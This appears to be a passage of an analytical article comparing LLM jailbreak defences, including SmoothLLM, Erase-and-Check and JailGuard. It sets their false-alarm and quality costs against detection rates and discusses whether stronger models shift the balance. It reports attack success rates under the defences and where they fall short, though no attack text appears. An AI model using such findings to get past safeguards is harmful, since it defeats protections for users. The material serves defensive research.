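Ji and colleagues compared several defences in 2024 on prompts with checkable requirements, such as answering entirely in lower case. The table shows the percentage of requirements that the answers met:

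| Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 44.7 | 60.8 |
| SmoothLLM, swap edits | 18.7 | 14.3 | 38.3 |
| Translate into French | 30.1 | 20.4 | 42.9 |
| Summarise | 29.1 | 25.7 | 42.5 |
| Correct the spelling and grammar | 42.9 | 29.7 | 55.5 |
| SemanticSmooth's learned choice | 44.2 | 31.1 | 58.7 |
| Erase-and-Check | 22.9 | 20.0 | 48.1 |

Vicuna's score fell by about a third with one-way translation and by more than half with swap edits. With the learned policy, which edits lightly when a prompt looks ordinary, it fell by only 2.6 points, and GPT-3.5's fell by 2.1. Llama 2's score fell by 13.6 points with the learned policy, but even correcting the spelling lowered it by 15.0. Llama 2 does the rewriting as well as the answering in this system, so it may have been bad at repeating a prompt accurately.

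The loss is probably smaller in casual conversation than on these prompts. If a summary drops "use no capital letters", the answer fails the test, though many users would still find it helpful.

### Answering the original instead

SmoothLLM can also take its vote on the altered copies and then answer the original prompt. Robey and colleagues tried this with ten copies, and instruction-following scores matched those of the undefended model at every editing rate. This version protected the models about as well as the usual one. PAIR prompts succeeded 43% of the time on Vicuna, compared with 47% under the usual version, and 25% of the time on GPT-4 under both.

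The printed description of the rule seems to contain an error. It sets the threshold at (N − 1)/N, so the system detects a jailbreak only if all N copies produce an objectionable answer, and otherwise answers the original prompt. An attack that worked in its original wording but failed on one edited copy would then succeed, which doesn't fit the low attack success rates in the results.

The results make sense if the system answers the original prompt only when the model answers every copy, and refuses otherwise. A single mistaken refusal would then block an ordinary request. If the model refuses 2% of the edited copies of a borderline question, a system with ten copies would refuse the question 18% of the time. The answers users did get would keep their full quality, but the system would refuse harmless questions that sound alarming more often than others.

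### Comparing the two prices

A test of answer quality can measure both kinds of loss if it counts a blocked prompt as a failure. Erase-and-Check only decides whether to let the user's text through, without changing it, yet Ji and colleagues found that Vicuna's score fell from 46.8% to 22.9%. They attribute the drop to false alarms. If the filter blocked easy and hard prompts equally often, it must have blocked about half of them.

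By the same arithmetic, a detector that wrongly blocked 13.8% of these prompts, JailGuard's false alarm rate, would reduce Vicuna's score from 46.8% to about 40.3%. Translation into French reduces it much further, to 30.1%, the same loss as a false alarm rate of 36%. The learned policy reduces it only to 44.2%, the same loss as a rate of 6%.

JailGuard's rate comes from a different model and different prompts, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that lightly editing every prompt can do less harm than a detector that blocks one prompt in seven. The balance also depends on how the system handles an alarm. If it asks the user to confirm a request instead of refusing it, a false alarm may delay the user by only a few seconds.

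### Do stronger models shift the balance?

A stronger model should read damaged text better, which helps both ordinary users and attackers. The defence improves only if false alarms fall faster than the number of attacks it catches.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an edit breaks an attack 30% of the time and sharply changes the answer to an ordinary question 2% of the time. Comparing the answers to eight edited copies then catches 94% of attacks and raises false alarms on 15% of ordinary prompts. If a better model halves both chances, detection drops to 73% and false alarms to 8%. If one prompt in 100 is an attack, the share of alarms that are real rises from 6% to 9%, but the number of missed attacks more than quadruples. The defender could edit more heavily to catch them, but that might bring the false alarms back.

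Evidence is mixed on how well strong models read damaged text. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), a study of how models handle scrambled words, cites a 2024 translation comparison in which GPT-4 was nearly as resilient to misspellings as humans.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 100 school mathematics problems. Step-by-step reasoning raised the model's accuracy on clean problems from 42% to 90%, but accuracy still fell to 70% when letters in the problems were swapped at a severity of 10%.

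*Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typing errors and spacing changes still lower accuracy by several percentage points, even in the largest models it tested. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, lost about as much accuracy as open-weight models under such changes, though extra padding around the prompt affected it relatively little. A defence that has the model answer altered text would therefore still have lowered the quality of answers from a leading commercial model of that time. These benchmarks contain no attacks, so they can't show whether attacks survive the same edits more often on stronger models.

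The most direct evidence on attacks is the small GPT-4o trial by Zhang and colleagues, in which detection improved by 2% to 13%. The sample contained no ordinary prompts, so the trial didn't measure false alarms. The attacks had also been selected because they worked on GPT-3.5, and some probably failed on GPT-4o even without edits. If GPT-4o refused all eight copies of such a prompt, JailGuard's rule for unanimous refusals would flag it. The improvement may therefore come partly from GPT-4o's better safety training, and it doesn't show that edits break attacks more easily on stronger models.

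In the 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues, however, SmoothLLM did not consistently protect newer models against fluent jailbreaks. A fair test would apply the same edits to ordinary prompts and to attacks that work on a current model, then measure both detection and false alarms.

Better safety training also reduces the number of successful attacks a detector can prevent. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 prompts are attacks, and that the model would refuse 90 of them without a detector. JailGuard's mixture would then prevent about nine successful attacks and still raise 1,369 false alarms, or about 160 for each attack prevented. If all 100 attacks would otherwise succeed, the ratio would be 16. To keep it at 16 on the safer model, the false alarm rate would have to fall tenfold, to about 1.4%.
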